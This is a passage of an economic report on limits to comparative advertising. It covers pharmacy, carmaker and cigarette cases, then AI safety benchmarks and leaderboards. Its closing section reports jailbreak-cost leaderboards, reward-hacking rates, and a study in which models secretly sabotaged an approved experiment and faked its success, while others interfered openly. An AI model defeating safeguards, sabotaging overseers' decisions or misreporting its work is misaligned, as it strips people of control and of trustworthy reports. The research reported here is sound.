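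In this account, a change of ownership, as well as the court order, helped make coordination possible. A business group bought Salcobrand in August 2007, and the new management hired executives from the other chains. This made it easier for the chains to communicate and gave them a chance to start again with a competitor that had no part in the earlier hostility. In a companion paper, *Collusive Price Leadership in Retail Pharmacies in Chile* (2017), Alé Chilet found that Cruz Verde's dominance in sales of a medicine helped explain the order in which the chains raised its price and how long the followers waited.

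In the December version, Hao disputed the role of trust and reported that the chains started with medicines with large sales and more price-sensitive buyers, roughly the reverse of Alé Chilet's order. Hao argued that loss-leading had been most valuable for these medicines, so the chains had the most reason to abandon it there once it stopped working.

The September version casts doubt on both accounts of the order in which prices rose. A medicine's type, its sales, its buyers' price sensitivity and how far below cost it sold together explain only 11 percent of the variation in when its price first rose. Adding the manufacturer's identity raises this to 64 percent. The order may therefore have depended mostly on which manufacturers were relaying messages at the time.

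Hao's view of the second round of increases, however, is now closer to Alé Chilet's. These increases spread at a little over half the speed of the first round, even though the chains already knew that the procedure worked. Hao's explanation is that a chain going first still could not be sure that the others wanted even higher prices. In one model, a chain's confidence grows with each success and falls with each failure. This model predicts that 68 medicines would reach the higher price level by early April 2008, close to the actual 70. A model with full confidence from the start predicts 106. The first model would be expected to do better because it has two extra parameters, which Hao chose to fit the same data. The two researchers had already studied trust in this case together in *Building Trust* (Hao and Alé-Chilet, 2023).

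If a lack of trust was the main obstacle to coordination, a restriction on comparison would matter less than these events suggest. It could end a price war, but the firms would still have to convince each other that they would cooperate.

### An explicit cartel

In January 2012, Chile's competition tribunal found that the chains had colluded on at least 206 of the 222 medicines in the authority's complaint. It sanctioned Cruz Verde and Salcobrand; FASA had already settled. The Supreme Court upheld the decision later that year, with record fines, according to Chile's contribution to the OECD's *Competition in the Healthcare Sector* (2025). Chile's note for the OECD's *Competition and Regulation in the Healthcare Sector* (2026) describes the case as a nationwide price-fixing scheme that helped prompt a 2009 reform of the country's competition law.

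The Chilean case is therefore evidence about explicit collusion that followed a restriction, and only weak evidence about tacit coordination. If anything, the timing suggests that the restriction was not enough to produce tacit coordination. The chains' attempts to raise prices failed for a month after the court order and succeeded once the manufacturers were passing on dates and prices. But a month is short, and the chains might eventually have raised prices without the manufacturers' help. They also had a history of collusion. In the 1990s, a Chilean competition body found that the main pharmacy chains had raised the prices of 80 medicines in concert.

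The chains argued that each had responded independently to a price leader. The tribunal accepted that the pattern of prices was consistent with either this or collusion, and it relied on emails and testimony to conclude that the chains had colluded. Without that evidence, even daily prices for hundreds of products would not have been enough to show whether the chains had an agreement.

### Bans on price advertising

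Evidence from other markets mostly concerns general advertising bans, which are broader than bans on comparison because they also stop sellers from advertising their own prices. The classic study is Lee Benham's *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses* (1972, reprinted by Competition Policy International in 2013), which compared American states that banned eyeglass advertising with states that allowed it. In 1963, people paid an average of about $33 for eyeglasses in states with bans and $26 in states without them. At the extremes, they paid about $37 in North Carolina, which had strict rules, and about $18 in Texas and Washington, DC, which had few.

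At the time, economists disagreed about whether advertising strengthened or weakened competition, and Benham's result went against the conventional view. Rubin (1997), in *Information Regulation (Incl. Regulation of Advertising)*, cites later work by Steiner, Marvel, Cady, Kwoka, Haas-Wilson and others as substantial evidence that advertising lowers prices. These studies cover subjects including prescription drugs, petrol and eye care.

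Benham found higher prices in states that banned advertising, but did not measure whether opticians coordinated. The bans may have let each optician charge more without coordinating, because customers did not know where to find a better offer. This seems more likely than coordination in a market with many local sellers, but average prices cannot show which occurred. States that banned advertising may also have differed in other ways, such as how strictly they regulated opticians, so the bans may not explain the whole price difference.

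Rubin also discusses a kind of advertisement closer to Cruz Verde's, in which a shop claims to charge $75 for something that costs $100 elsewhere. Regulators sometimes treat such claims as deceptive if few customers pay the higher price. Rubin argues that restricting them is likely to raise prices even when some mislead people. The advertisements attract price-conscious customers, other shops respond with lower prices, and the original advertiser may then have to cut its own price to $70. In support, Rubin cites a finding by Bond and Murphy that department stores using such reference prices charged less than the average of their competitors. That finding does not show that a ban would have raised those stores' prices.

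### When sellers could advertise prices again

Cases where a restriction was lifted offer a better test, because researchers can follow the same shops before and after. In 1996, the US Supreme Court struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising alcohol prices. Milyo and Waldfogel (1999), in *The Effect of Price Advertising on Prices*, compared shops there with shops in neighbouring Massachusetts. Shops that began to advertise sharply cut the prices of the products they advertised, but the prices of other products did not fall in the same way. If this is typical, a restriction might raise prices mainly on the few products that sellers would otherwise have promoted. In Chile's price war, the chains likewise competed hardest on well-known medicines.

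Israel went further in 2015 by requiring large supermarket chains to publish their prices online. Ater and Rigbi (2023), in *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising*, found that prices fell by 4 to 5 percent. News organisations used the published data to compare the chains, and cheaper chains cited the results in their advertisements. Nearly the reverse happened in Chile, where shoppers lost access to public comparisons and prices rose. The price changes differed greatly in size, but no one has shown that Israel's supermarkets were in a cartel beforehand.

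Both studies measure prices, and their results can be explained without assuming that sellers had been coordinating before. The selective cuts in Rhode Island look like individual shops competing for customers. The Israeli rule also made it easier for the chains to see each other's prices, so its effect combines transparency for customers with transparency for competitors.

### A simulated ban on comparative advertisements

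*Push-Me Pull-You* (Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2015) studied a ban that would apply only to comparative advertisements. It used data on American over-the-counter painkillers, a market where brands such as Tylenol, Advil and Aleve often attack each other by name. Co-author Jura Liaukonyte had watched more than 4,000 television advertisements from 2001 to 2005 and recorded which rivals each one targeted. The researchers combined her records with spending data to calculate how much each brand spent on attacking each of the others.

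The harm from these attacks was inferred rather than observed directly, on the assumption that each brand keeps spending until the last dollar of advertising brings in one dollar of profit. On this assumption, an extra dollar that Advil spent attacking Tylenol cost Tylenol about $2 in profit. Ads that only promoted the brand itself did much less harm. An extra dollar that Tylenol spent on these ads cost each rival between 3 and 18 cents. Attacks also helped brands that were not involved. When Aleve spent an extra dollar attacking Tylenol, Advil gained 33 cents, because some customers who left Tylenol went to Advil.

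In the simulated ban, total advertising fell sharply and every brand's profit rose, while prices and market shares stayed largely the same. The brands gained mainly because they stopped spending money on attacks that hurt their targets more than they helped the attacker. Competition in advertising softened without coordination, since each brand in the model acts on its own.

The brands have a reason to want a restriction, because any brand that stopped its attacks alone would lose profit, but all of them would gain if a rule made everyone stop. An agreement among the brands to stop would be an example of Lande and Marvel's third type of collusion.

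The finding that prices hardly change depends on how the model treats advertising. In the model, an advertisement changes buyers' opinion of a painkiller's quality, but not how many buyers compare prices or how strongly they respond to price. The simulation therefore leaves out the main way a restriction would be expected to raise prices, and its result cannot be applied to campaigns like Cruz Verde's, which told shoppers who was cheapest.

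## Have limits on comparison weakened competition over safety or quality?

From 2002 to 2017, the main carmakers selling in Europe had an understanding not to advertise any car as more recyclable than the law required. Chile's pharmacies wanted higher prices, whereas the carmakers were avoiding competition over a quality of the product itself, which makes their case closer to AI safety testing. Limits on comparison have also affected bulletproof vests, where the quality at stake was protection, and cigarettes, where it was harm to the smoker. There is good evidence that such limits can weaken competition over quality, but evidence that the products themselves became worse or improved more slowly is much harder to find.

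### The carmakers' agreement

EU law required new cars to be at least 85 percent recyclable and 95 percent recoverable, a broader measure that also counts material burned for energy. Manufacturers had to publish information about how recyclable their designs were, partly so that buyers could consider it. They were free to exceed these minimums and advertise that they had.

In *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used minutes, emails and interviews to reconstruct what the carmakers did. On 29 May 2002, they met twice through ACEA, their European trade association, and at both meetings a participant told the others that recycling was not a competitive issue and that they should not use the published information to compete. According to a note of another meeting from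 that period, a manufacturer whose cars exceeded the targets should recalculate the figures so that they stayed around 85 and 95 percent.

The carmakers worried about regulators. At a meeting in November 2005, ACEA asked them not to give the authorities the impression that meeting the targets was easy. Participants also noted that if one manufacturer publicised excellent figures, the authorities might impose stricter targets on everyone. Employees of Opel, Ford and Jaguar Land Rover later gave the CMA the same reason. A Jaguar Land Rover employee wrote that even when seeking official approval for a new model, the companies would stop the calculation at 85.1 percent.

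The theory of comparison restrictions considers what buyers and rivals can see, but leaves out regulators. In this case, keeping buyers uninformed also helped keep regulators from learning how far the industry could exceed the legal minimum. A manufacturer that advertised a high figure might have gained some customers, but it might also have led regulators to raise the minimum for it and its rivals.

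In June 2007, the carmakers met at Mercedes-Benz's headquarters in Stuttgart and wrote down the understanding. The document, called the ELV Charta (for "end-of-life vehicles"), committed them to "avoid competitive race" in publishing recycling data. It also extended the understanding to the share or weight of recycled material in new cars. Renault, which had publicised a target of 50 kilograms per car by 2015, obtained an exception for recycled material. The carmakers updated the document in 2008, 2010 and 2016. In 2010, an ACEA working group decided not to approve it formally because it might cause antitrust problems, but kept it as the basis for a future position paper.

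### Policing the advertisements

Advertisements are public, so the carmakers could easily check on each other. In May 2007, they discussed a video on Renault's website with claims of 95 percent recyclability. They concluded that it conflicted with ACEA's position, and the minutes record that Renault's representative would ask for a correction.

A longer dispute concerned the Nissan Leaf, an electric car that Nissan advertised as 99 percent recyclable. In January 2011, a Ford employee reminded Nissan that the industry had agreed never to state figures above 85 percent, to avoid encouraging legislators to raise the legal minimum. Nissan promised that its press releases would keep to the legal minimums while it discussed the matter internally. In August, a Jaguar Land Rover employee found the 99 percent claim on Nissan's website and complained to Nissan, ACEA and the SMMT, the British carmakers'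 trade body. The claim was still there a month later, and the employee suggested that the companies either drop the position they had held for about ten years or officially ask Nissan to comply.

In the theory of coordination, the usual punishment for cheating is a return to competition. The carmakers could have done this by dropping the position, but they seem never to have gone that far. In 2010, the same employee had warned colleagues that a breach would lead to censure by ACEA, but he told the CMA that censure meant an intense discussion among technical managers.

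The trade bodies helped enforce the agreement. According to the CMA's announcement, *Car industry settles competition law case*, ACEA chaired meetings and intervened when manufacturers broke the terms, and the SMMT settled a few disputes. In 2009, for example, the SMMT removed Renault's target for recycled material from a draft industry report after Jaguar Land Rover objected.

Companies also restrained their own staff. Ford employees working on a publicity campaign in 2009 wanted to say that at least 85 percent of a Ford was recyclable. A colleague told them to say only that Ford's cars met the legal requirements, because the ACEA agreement did not allow more. In 2007, a Mitsubishi importer competing for a customer asked how recyclable one Mitsubishi model was. A Mitsubishi employee replied that giving the real maximum would make the "gentleman's agreement" meaningless.

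The agreement probably lasted 15 years despite such mild penalties because companies had little to gain by breaking it. An Opel employee told the CMA that individual customers were not interested in recyclability at the time, although leasing companies and other commercial customers might have been. The best-documented breaches came from Renault and Nissan, which then belonged to the same business group. A Nissan employee thought that Renault had publicised its recycling efforts because it had invested heavily in them. This is consistent with the idea that companies with the best results have the most to gain from comparison.

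### Did the agreement make cars less recyclable?

On 1 April 2025, the European Commission fined 15 carmakers and ACEA about €458 million (Paulic, *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA €458 million*). The UK's CMA fined ten carmakers and two trade bodies £77.7 million on the same day. Mercedes-Benz paid nothing in either case because it had revealed the cartel. The fines covered an agreement on advertising and a separate agreement not to pay the firms that handled scrapped cars. The advertising agreement accounted for about £61.9 million, or 80 percent, of the UK total.

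The Commission said that the carmakers had wanted to keep buyers from considering recycling when choosing a car, which could reduce the pressure on companies to do more than the law required. But the CMA made no finding on whether the conduct affected competition or customers. It judged the agreement harmful by its nature, so it did not have to measure the effects. Renault maintained that the practices did not financially harm consumers, according to *Carmakers fined £461m in UK and Europe for not competing*.

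A 2013 Ford training presentation is the clearest sign that the agreement influenced more than advertising. It stated that recycling was a non-competitive item in the industry, so Ford should not aim to exceed the legal requirements. A Ford employee gave the CMA a different reason, saying that the company could do more for the environment in other areas. Some manufacturers gave the CMA evidence that they had invested in exceeding the legal minimum, but the CMA did not need to assess it. In 2017, a Jaguar Land Rover employee was still urging colleagues to get ahead of competitors in using recycled plastic, even though the company could not advertise the results.

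The carmakers' main defence was that the figures were misleading. A Ford employee argued that people can recycle almost any part of a car given enough time and money, so a higher figure reflects a different calculation rather than a better design. This argument has some merit, since Nissan's 99 percent came from a Japanese definition of recyclability that includes burning material for energy, which the European definition excludes. But most of the complaints to Nissan were about breaking the agreement rather than about accuracy.

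If the defence is right, the agreement on recyclability may have done little harm, because companies would have been competing over calculations. The argument is less convincing for recycled material, since using more of it changes what goes into the car. The carmakers avoided publishing how much they used partly because regulators could have turned those amounts into a legal minimum. Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* (2025) notes that Renault received a lower EU fine because it could show it had asked for an exemption on this point.

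### Body armour

The performance of a bulletproof vest can decide whether its wearer survives. In 1994, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against a trade association of vest manufacturers. The order, summarised in *Personal Protective Armor Association, Inc.; Prohibited Trade Practices, and Affirmative Corrective Actions* (1994), bars the association from making agreements with its members that restrict comparative advertising. It also bars the association from restricting truthful advertising about prices, availability or performance, but allows it to act against false or deceptive claims.

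The order also protects manufacturers' freedom to offer guarantees, warranties and product-liability insurance. Buyers can infer something about quality from these, because a guarantee is likely to cost the maker of an unreliable vest more than the maker of a good one. Barigozzi and Peitz's model of comparative advertising relies on a similar idea, that a false claim is expensive for a firm with a poor product. Buyers cannot easily test a vest before relying on it, so an association that limited both comparisons and guarantees would remove two of their main ways to tell good vests from bad ones.

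The case is weak evidence about the quality of the vests. Because the association settled, the FTC did not have to prove its allegations at trial. The order prohibits certain restrictions, but it does not establish that the association had imposed all of them or that its members' vests became less protective.

The body-armour order shows that the FTC was willing to protect comparison even where a misleading claim could lead to deaths. According to *Comparative Advertising Law in the US*, the FTC's general position is that industry self-regulation should not limit comparative advertising. But three decades before the order, the FTC had itself arranged such a limit for cigarettes.

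### The tar derby

Cigarette makers share an interest in not reminding customers that smoking is dangerous. But a single company can gain by suggesting that its brand is less dangerous than others, because it wins customers from competitors and bears only part of the lost sales if people smoke less. The economist John Calfee, then at the FTC, argued in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (1985) that this incentive was strongest for small firms and repeatedly led companies to break the industry's silence about health.

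In the early 1950s, as research linked smoking to lung cancer, companies ran advertisements that played on smokers' fears. Cigarette sales fell by 2.8 percent in 1953 and 6.1 percent in 1954, and Calfee thought the advertisements were partly responsible. The FTC's 1955 guidelines ended nearly all health claims but still let companies advertise tar and nicotine levels they could prove.

Competition over these figures grew rapidly in 1957, after *Reader's Digest* and *Consumer Reports* published laboratory measurements for individual brands. Lorillard improved the filter on its Kent cigarettes and advertised that they had less tar and nicotine than any other filter brand, sometimes with bar graphs comparing Kent with its rivals. Other companies changed their cigarettes and advertised the new numbers, in a contest people called the "tar derby". In 1959, five of the six large manufacturers launched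 new filter brands, most of them very low in tar and nicotine.

After decades of almost no change, average nicotine per cigarette, weighted by sales, fell about 40 percent, from 3.01 milligrams in 1955 to 2.76 in 1957 and 1.82 in 1959. Tar probably fell by a similar proportion. In 1951, the FTC had officially found that such reductions were technically impossible.

Late in 1959, the FTC told cigarette manufacturers that it would treat any low-tar claim as a health claim and require scientific evidence of a significant benefit. Researchers could not provide such evidence until the 1970s because lung cancer takes so long to develop. In February 1960, the FTC announced that the whole industry had agreed to stop advertising tar and nicotine levels.

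The agreement helped some companies more than others. Reynolds and American Tobacco, the two largest, had never advertised these levels and expected to benefit. Smaller firms had just spent heavily on low-tar brands, and Brown and Williamson reportedly resisted strongly before giving in. One advertiser said a company could now make a better product but not tell customers what made it better.

Companies could monitor each other as well after the agreement as before it, because the major manufacturers had their own laboratories and could test competitors' cigarettes. Smokers no longer saw the figures in advertisements, though *Reader's Digest* went on publishing some test results.

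### Did the ban slow progress?

Calfee argued that the ban on tar and nicotine figures in cigarette advertising weakened competition over safety. The average nicotine level rose slightly in 1960, to 1.93 milligrams. In 1963, *Reader's Digest* reported that tar and nicotine in filter cigarettes had hardly changed since 1961, and it blamed the ban for removing companies' reason to improve them. The averages for all cigarettes continued to fall, but much more slowly, and probably because smokers were switching brands. Progress resumed in the late 1960s after the FTC changed its policy. *Time* reported that the FTC had decided consumers might want tar and nicotine figures, and that it allowed them as long as companies made no health claims alongside them.

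CNN Money's *Joe Camel* (1997) reports Calfee's estimate that about half of the improvement in cigarettes since 1957 came during the two and a half years of the tar derby. Calfee also argues in *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986) that FTC regulation halted beneficial developments.

The timing supports Calfee's argument. Tar and nicotine levels fell quickly when companies could advertise them, barely changed in filter cigarettes when they could not, and began falling again after the policy changed. The magazines' tests alone cannot explain this pattern, because *Reader's Digest* continued to publish results during the ban and progress still slowed. But there is no comparison group, and manufacturers may have made the easiest reductions first. Calfee also warned that the data are of unknown quality, especially for 1962 to 1967, when almost nobody published measurements by brand.

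### Was less tar safer?

The National Cancer Institute (2001) says that 1950s advertising drew smokers to brands that were "presumably" safer. Another of its monographs criticises the tar derby for producing inconsistent claims that gave consumers no meaningful way to compare brands. According to Stanford's collection of tobacco advertisements, brands used dubious science to support their figures. Calfee disagreed, noting that the magazines used well-established laboratories and that manufacturers sometimes had their own numbers checked by the same laboratories.

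Even accurate measurements did not show how much tar a smoker would get. The figures came from machines that smoked every cigarette the same way, whereas people who switch to a weaker cigarette may inhale more deeply or smoke more of it. American Tobacco later advertised that ten packs of its Carlton cigarettes contained less tar than one pack of certain other brands. In 1995, the FTC ordered it to stop because the machine ratings did not account for these changes in how people smoke, so smokers would not necessarily get less tar.

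Calfee acknowledges some of this uncertainty in his paper. By 1985, researchers generally accepted that lower tar reduced the risk of lung cancer and some other cancers, but they had not agreed that it reduced heart disease. The case for low-tar cigarettes has since weakened. In 2006, a US federal court found that the major manufacturers had falsely marketed them as less harmful.

The tar derby may also have reassured people who would otherwise have smoked less. Cigarette sales per person rose quickly from 1957 to 1959, even as estimated nicotine consumption per person fell. That estimate relied on machine measurements, so it may have missed some of the nicotine smokers took in.

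The ban therefore seems to have slowed improvement in what the machines measured, but this does not mean that it caused deaths. Companies competed to improve the number they could advertise, which was a poor guide to safety. The 1995 order was a narrower remedy. It stopped American Tobacco from claiming without evidence that many packs of its cigarettes gave smokers less tar than one pack of another brand, but still let it show the ratings of single packs side by side.

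### Emission controls

Carmakers have also been accused of agreeing to limit quality directly. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the American carmakers' trade association and the four largest manufacturers, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution-control equipment for cars. The defendants settled later that year without a trial, so no court decided whether they had delayed cleaner cars.

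In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million over an agreement with Daimler, then the owner of Mercedes-Benz, on diesel cars. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. The companies had agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from exhaust, and had avoided competing to clean emissions better than the law required. As the CMA notes, the Commission found that this was liable to restrict competition over the cars' features and limit customers' choice.

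Unlike the recycling agreement, which concerned what the companies would advertise, the emissions agreements concerned what they would build. The CMA noted that it had not found a restriction on the features of cars in the recycling case. The emissions cases show that rivals may want to avoid competing over quality, but they are not evidence that limits on comparison cause this.

### Agreements, official rules and evidence of harm

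| Case | Source of the limit | What the limit covered | Evidence that quality suffered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car recycling, 2002–2017 | Agreement among carmakers | Advertising of recyclability and recycled material | One company's training material discouraged exceeding the minimum; the UK authority did not assess effects |
| Body armour, 1994 order | Alleged restrictions by a trade association | Comparisons, performance claims and guarantees | None in the order |
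| Cigarettes, 1960–1966 | Industry agreement arranged by the FTC | Advertising of tar and nicotine | Measured levels fell more slowly, but they were a poor guide to safety |
| US smog controls, 1969 lawsuit | Alleged agreement among carmakers | Development and installation of equipment | Alleged delay, never tested at trial |
| EU diesel emissions, 2021 decision | Agreement among carmakers | Exhaust-cleaning technology | Companies avoided doing better than the law required |

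The recycling agreement comes closest to Lande and Marvel's idea of firms fixing the rules of competition, since each carmaker still decided how recyclable to make its cars. The cigarette ban had the same form, but a regulator designed it and threatened to act against companies that ignored it. The ban is also the only limit on comparison discussed here that has product measurements from before, during and after it was in force.

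None of the cases shows rivals tacitly reaching a common level of quality. The carmakers had regular meetings, a written document and trade bodies to settle disputes, but still had trouble getting Renault and Nissan to comply. The cigarette companies had strong reasons to avoid the subject of health, yet they competed over tar until the FTC intervened.

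## Are AI developers restricted from comparing safety results today?

In 2026, several organisations published safety comparisons of AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, naming the model behind each result. They probably could not have done this if a law generally barred such comparisons. An agreement among developers is harder to rule out, because it would not bind outside testers and could stay private for years, as the carmakers' agreement did. But Anthropic researchers also published tests of competitors' models that year, which such an agreement would presumably have prevented.

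Narrower restrictions do exist. The owner of one safety benchmark controls how people may report its results, some developers have kept their models out of that benchmark, and some companies' terms of service limit what customers may test or publish.

### AILuminate's rules

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. It tests chatbots with prompts that a user might write to cause harm or self-harm, and automated evaluators judge which answers break the benchmark's standard. A chatbot's grade depends on how many such answers it gives compared with a reference system based on two small, freely available models. It is graded "Good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many as the reference system, and "Poor" if it gives more than 3 times as many.

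MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow an official grade to be compared only with another official grade from the same version and language of the benchmark, not with results from other benchmarks. Only grades that MLCommons has published may appear in public, and anyone who cites one must give the benchmark's version and language. Developers can prepare with practice tests, one of which uses the same private evaluator as the official test, but no one may publish practice results. A system's owner may discuss them internally if it labels them unofficial.

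These rules restrict which evidence people may use in a comparison, but they don't stop anyone from naming a rival. If two chatbots had official grades in English from the same version of the test, the developer with the higher grade could advertise that. Most of the rules would make a comparison more accurate.

These restrictions have a stronger effect when a developer opts out of the benchmark. The English edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three models that qualified for testing but have no published grade: a preview of xAI's Grok 3, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron Super. MLCommons says the providers either prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit their results, but does not specify which did which. Since nobody may publish unofficial results, including researchers who have run a practice test on the model, opting out removes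 a model from public AILuminate comparisons altogether.

The three models date from early 2025, so the list is weak evidence about what these companies would allow now.

The Chinese edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 systems but identifies them only by number, because the benchmark was still under development. Three systems were graded "Very Good", ten "Good" and two "Fair". Buyers could see how much the systems varied but not which to choose. If MLCommons told each developer its own system's number, the developer could also see how it ranked, and would know more than its customers.

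### Benchmark clauses in terms of service

Companies can also restrict comparison through their customer contracts. The 12 May version of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) forbade business customers from using any tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark any Services". The ban covered ordinary performance tests as well as attempts to break the model's safeguards, whether or not the customer published anything.

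The company behind Grok, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) in its contracts, has replaced those terms. The general restrictions in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, no longer mention benchmarks, but they refer customers to a separate acceptable use policy, which may contain further limits. The new terms also treat "performance information relating to the Services" as confidential and let SpaceXSI ask a court to stop a customer from disclosing confidential information. Customers also need written approval to use the company's name.

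It is unclear how much the confidentiality clause prevents. Customers own the answers the model gives them, and the clause exempts information they develop independently. A customer could argue that a safety score calculated from those answers is its own information. But a cautious company might not want to test that argument in court, so the clause could discourage comparisons it does not clearly forbid.

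Two other leading developers have less restrictive terms. As of November 2026, the use restrictions in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from reverse engineering the service or using it to build a competing product, but do not mention benchmarks. The restrictions in OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 have no benchmark clause either, though OpenAI may have changed its terms since then. Both companies also require customers to follow separate usage policies. The terms of Google, Meta and Microsoft may differ from these.

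A contract can hinder safety testing without mentioning benchmarks. OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids customers to bypass the service's "protective measures or safety mitigations", which is what a test of safeguards usually tries to do. It also forbids either party to use the other's name in marketing materials without written permission. Read literally, that clause would cover an advertisement comparing a customer's own model with OpenAI's, though it is probably aimed at companies that imply an endorsement.

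Some smaller AI companies' terms explicitly ban benchmarking or publishing benchmarks. According to *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, the May 2026 terms of Luma AI, which makes video-generation models, did not let users "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Restrictions* records a broader clause at Fireworks AI, which runs other developers' models for its customers. Its terms of 10 July 2026 forbade using the service for "benchmarking or competitive analysis". Either company may have changed its terms since ConductAtlas archived them.

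ConductAtlas also counts 281 platforms with the same type of clause as Luma's, but that figure must include restrictions on use in general, not just benchmark bans. Its examples of the type include Tinder's rule against displaying phone numbers and Mailchimp's rule against sending its content through other services.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in November 2025 and found substantial variation. The developers are therefore unlikely to have copied a common rule, though companies with different contracts could still share an understanding about publicity.

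### Public comparisons in 2026

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a leaderboard that ranks models by how much it would cost to defeat their safeguards. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the researchers broke known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past safeguards, into components and built a toolkit that automatically recombined them. They ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. For each model, they estimated how much an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons or hacking.

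Developing an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field cost $58, and developing one for hacking alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, covers many more models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. Two of the benchmarks measure how often a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. Another measures reward hacking, which is when a model working as an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. These are results for three models that Gray Swan added in November:

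| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Gray Swan also lets anyone reuse its charts and data with credit, and it offers press kits for individual models. A developer that did well could use the results in an advertisement, which is nearly the opposite of MLCommons' policy on unofficial results.

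The newest comparison is a safety index that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched on 1 December to help users and decision-makers choose between models. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests, which counts for more, with how often it answers similar but harmless ones. Without the second measure, a model that refused everything would come first. The index concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgment, such as bias and manipulation.

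NVIDIA, whose model is on AILuminate's opt-out list, helped develop a risk classification that Artificial Analysis launched alongside the index. NVIDIA may have stayed out of AILuminate for reasons specific to that benchmark.

Some comparisons rate developers rather than models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) contains experts' grades for eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

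Developers have also tested each other's models, sometimes by arrangement, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a joint evaluation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, placed models from six developers in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a model working at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to describe itself, but its manager has heard the objections and decided to go ahead.

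Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a file with zeros so that the training would appear to succeed while changing nothing. Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but several interfered openly, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, which did so in 13 of 20 runs.

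In this case, a developer published unfavourable results about named rivals as well as its own models. This is the best evidence against an industry-wide understanding that developers should not compare themselves with each other. Still, most of the 2026 comparisons came from outsiders. According to FAR.AI, developers had usually described their safeguards in their own terms and compared each model only with its predecessor. This pattern could result from an understanding among developers, or from each one deciding separately to avoid comparisons that might be expensive or embarrassing.

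The benchmark clauses do not seem to have kept Grok out of these comparisons. FAR.AI published results for Grok 4.5 less than three months after the date of xAI's terms banning benchmarking, and Lynch and colleagues tested Grok 4.3. Both groups may have had permission, or access under different terms. Some testers may have dropped a comparison because of such a clause, but published results would not show those cases.

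### Why comparison is difficult even without restrictions

Buyers who rely on developers' own reports struggle to compare them. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. Some contained dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful. Developers often ran different tests, and when two of them reported the same benchmark, they might have used different versions or subsets of the questions, given the model different tools, or let it reason for longer.

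Some developers have also published little about their models. Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with extensive documentation, according to Campsie and colleagues. A customer who wanted to compare earlier versions with Claude or GPT would have had little information, even if no contract or benchmark rule had restricted the comparison.

Outsiders often cannot check the figures that developers publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card for these two 2026 models with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that several of Anthropic's strongest results depended on internal testing methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers could not use. Similar practices were common at the other two companies, which gave less information than Anthropic about how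 their models compared with competitors'.

Simula also found unfavourable safety results that were easy to miss. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Claude Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, but under a reassuring headline, so a buyer with all the relevant information could still get the wrong impression.

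Independent leaderboards solve some of these problems by running the same test on every model, but each leaderboard measures something different. FAR.AI and Gray Swan both found OpenAI's safeguards stronger than Google's. In FAR.AI's July results, a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's model would cost at least 45 times as much as one for Google's. In Gray Swan's November results, which cover newer models, a single attack with a chemical weapons request was about four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra.

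The same data can make the gap between the models look larger or smaller. If an attacker makes 50 independent attempts, each with the success rate that Gray Swan measured for chemical weapons, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.014)^50, or about 51 percent, for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 95 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. By this measure, OpenAI's model looks less than twice as secure, and neither looks very safe. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may block an account long before the fiftieth, so the calculation shows only how much the choice of measure affects the comparison.

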